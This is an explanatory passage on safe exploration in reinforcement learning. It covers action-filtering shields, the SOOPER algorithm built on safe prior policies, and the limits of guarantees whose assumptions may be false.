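A shield is a filter between the agent and the environment. It allows an action if the agent can still avoid danger after every possible result, and otherwise replaces it with an action that meets this condition. The agent can then learn with any algorithm, because its safety no longer depends on its policy.

In Sutton and Barto's cliff walk, a shield would block every move onto a cliff square, so Q-learning could still move at random 10% of the time and walk along the edge without falling. However, the designers need to know where the cliff is. If their map leaves out one of the ten cliff squares, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off each time it passes that square, even after it has learned the path.

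The agent may also come to depend on the shield. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the agent never updates its estimate for a blocked move. Every other move has a negative reward, so the blocked moves end up with the highest estimates. If the designers remove the shield after training, the agent will step off the cliff on its first move.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine a filter with a learned model and a cautious policy. This policy, the prior, must be safe under every model that the designers consider plausible, and they may obtain it from a simulator or from old data. At each step, their algorithm SOOPER checks whether

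$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t Q(s_t, a_t) < d$$

The sum is the cost so far, and $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come if the agent takes the proposed action and the prior takes over afterwards. If the condition fails, the prior chooses the action instead. For example, if the limit is 3, the cost so far is 1.2 and there is no discounting, the agent can take an action with an estimate of 1.5 but not one with an estimate of 2.

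The agent practises in its learned model between real episodes. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would earn. It therefore learns to avoid the switch whenever it can safely earn more. Bonuses for visiting uncertain states encourage it to collect data that will let the filter intervene less often.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and the average loss compared with the best safe policy tends to zero. Besides a safe prior, they assume Gaussian noise, a model with reliable error bounds, and known limits on how abruptly the environment, the reward and the cost can change. The practical version estimates the model's error from how much several neural networks disagree, and the theorem doesn't show that this estimate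 is reliable.

In five simulated tasks, the prior came from an environment that behaved differently from the one where the agent then learned. SOOPER was the only method tested that stayed within the limit throughout training on all five. The team also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the car ended with about twice the prior's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. A limit on expected cost still allows the car to hit a tyre in a single run. Wendl and colleagues leave two extensions to future work: constraints that keep the agent out of particular states with high probability, and learning without resets between episodes.

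### Missed rewards and false assumptions

An agent that must be safe at every step can lose reward without being able to detect the loss. Suppose the robot must never be wrecked and knows only that CROWD is harmless. It will take CROWD forever and earn an average of 9 per delivery. In the city with the harmless tunnel, this is 3 points less per delivery than it could earn, but the robot can't learn this from anything it observes on CROWD.

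The probability $\delta$ also covers only part of the risk, because the guarantees hold only if their assumptions are true. Suppose the designers think there is a 5% chance that an assumption is false. With $\delta = 0.001$, the total chance of a violation may be as high as 5.1%. Making $\delta$ a thousand times smaller would require the agent to use more data and act more cautiously, but would lower this bound only to about 5.0%, so the designers would do better to check the assumption.

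Some assumptions are much easier to check than others. The designers can test a baseline policy by running it. If 300 deliveries through the square cause no wreck, they can be 95% confident that the failure probability of CROWD is below 1%. But a bound on how abruptly danger can change, or on a model's error, must also hold in places where the agent has never been. No amount of data from the safe region can confirm that it does, just as the designers can't learn what is in the tunnel from deliveries on the other routes.
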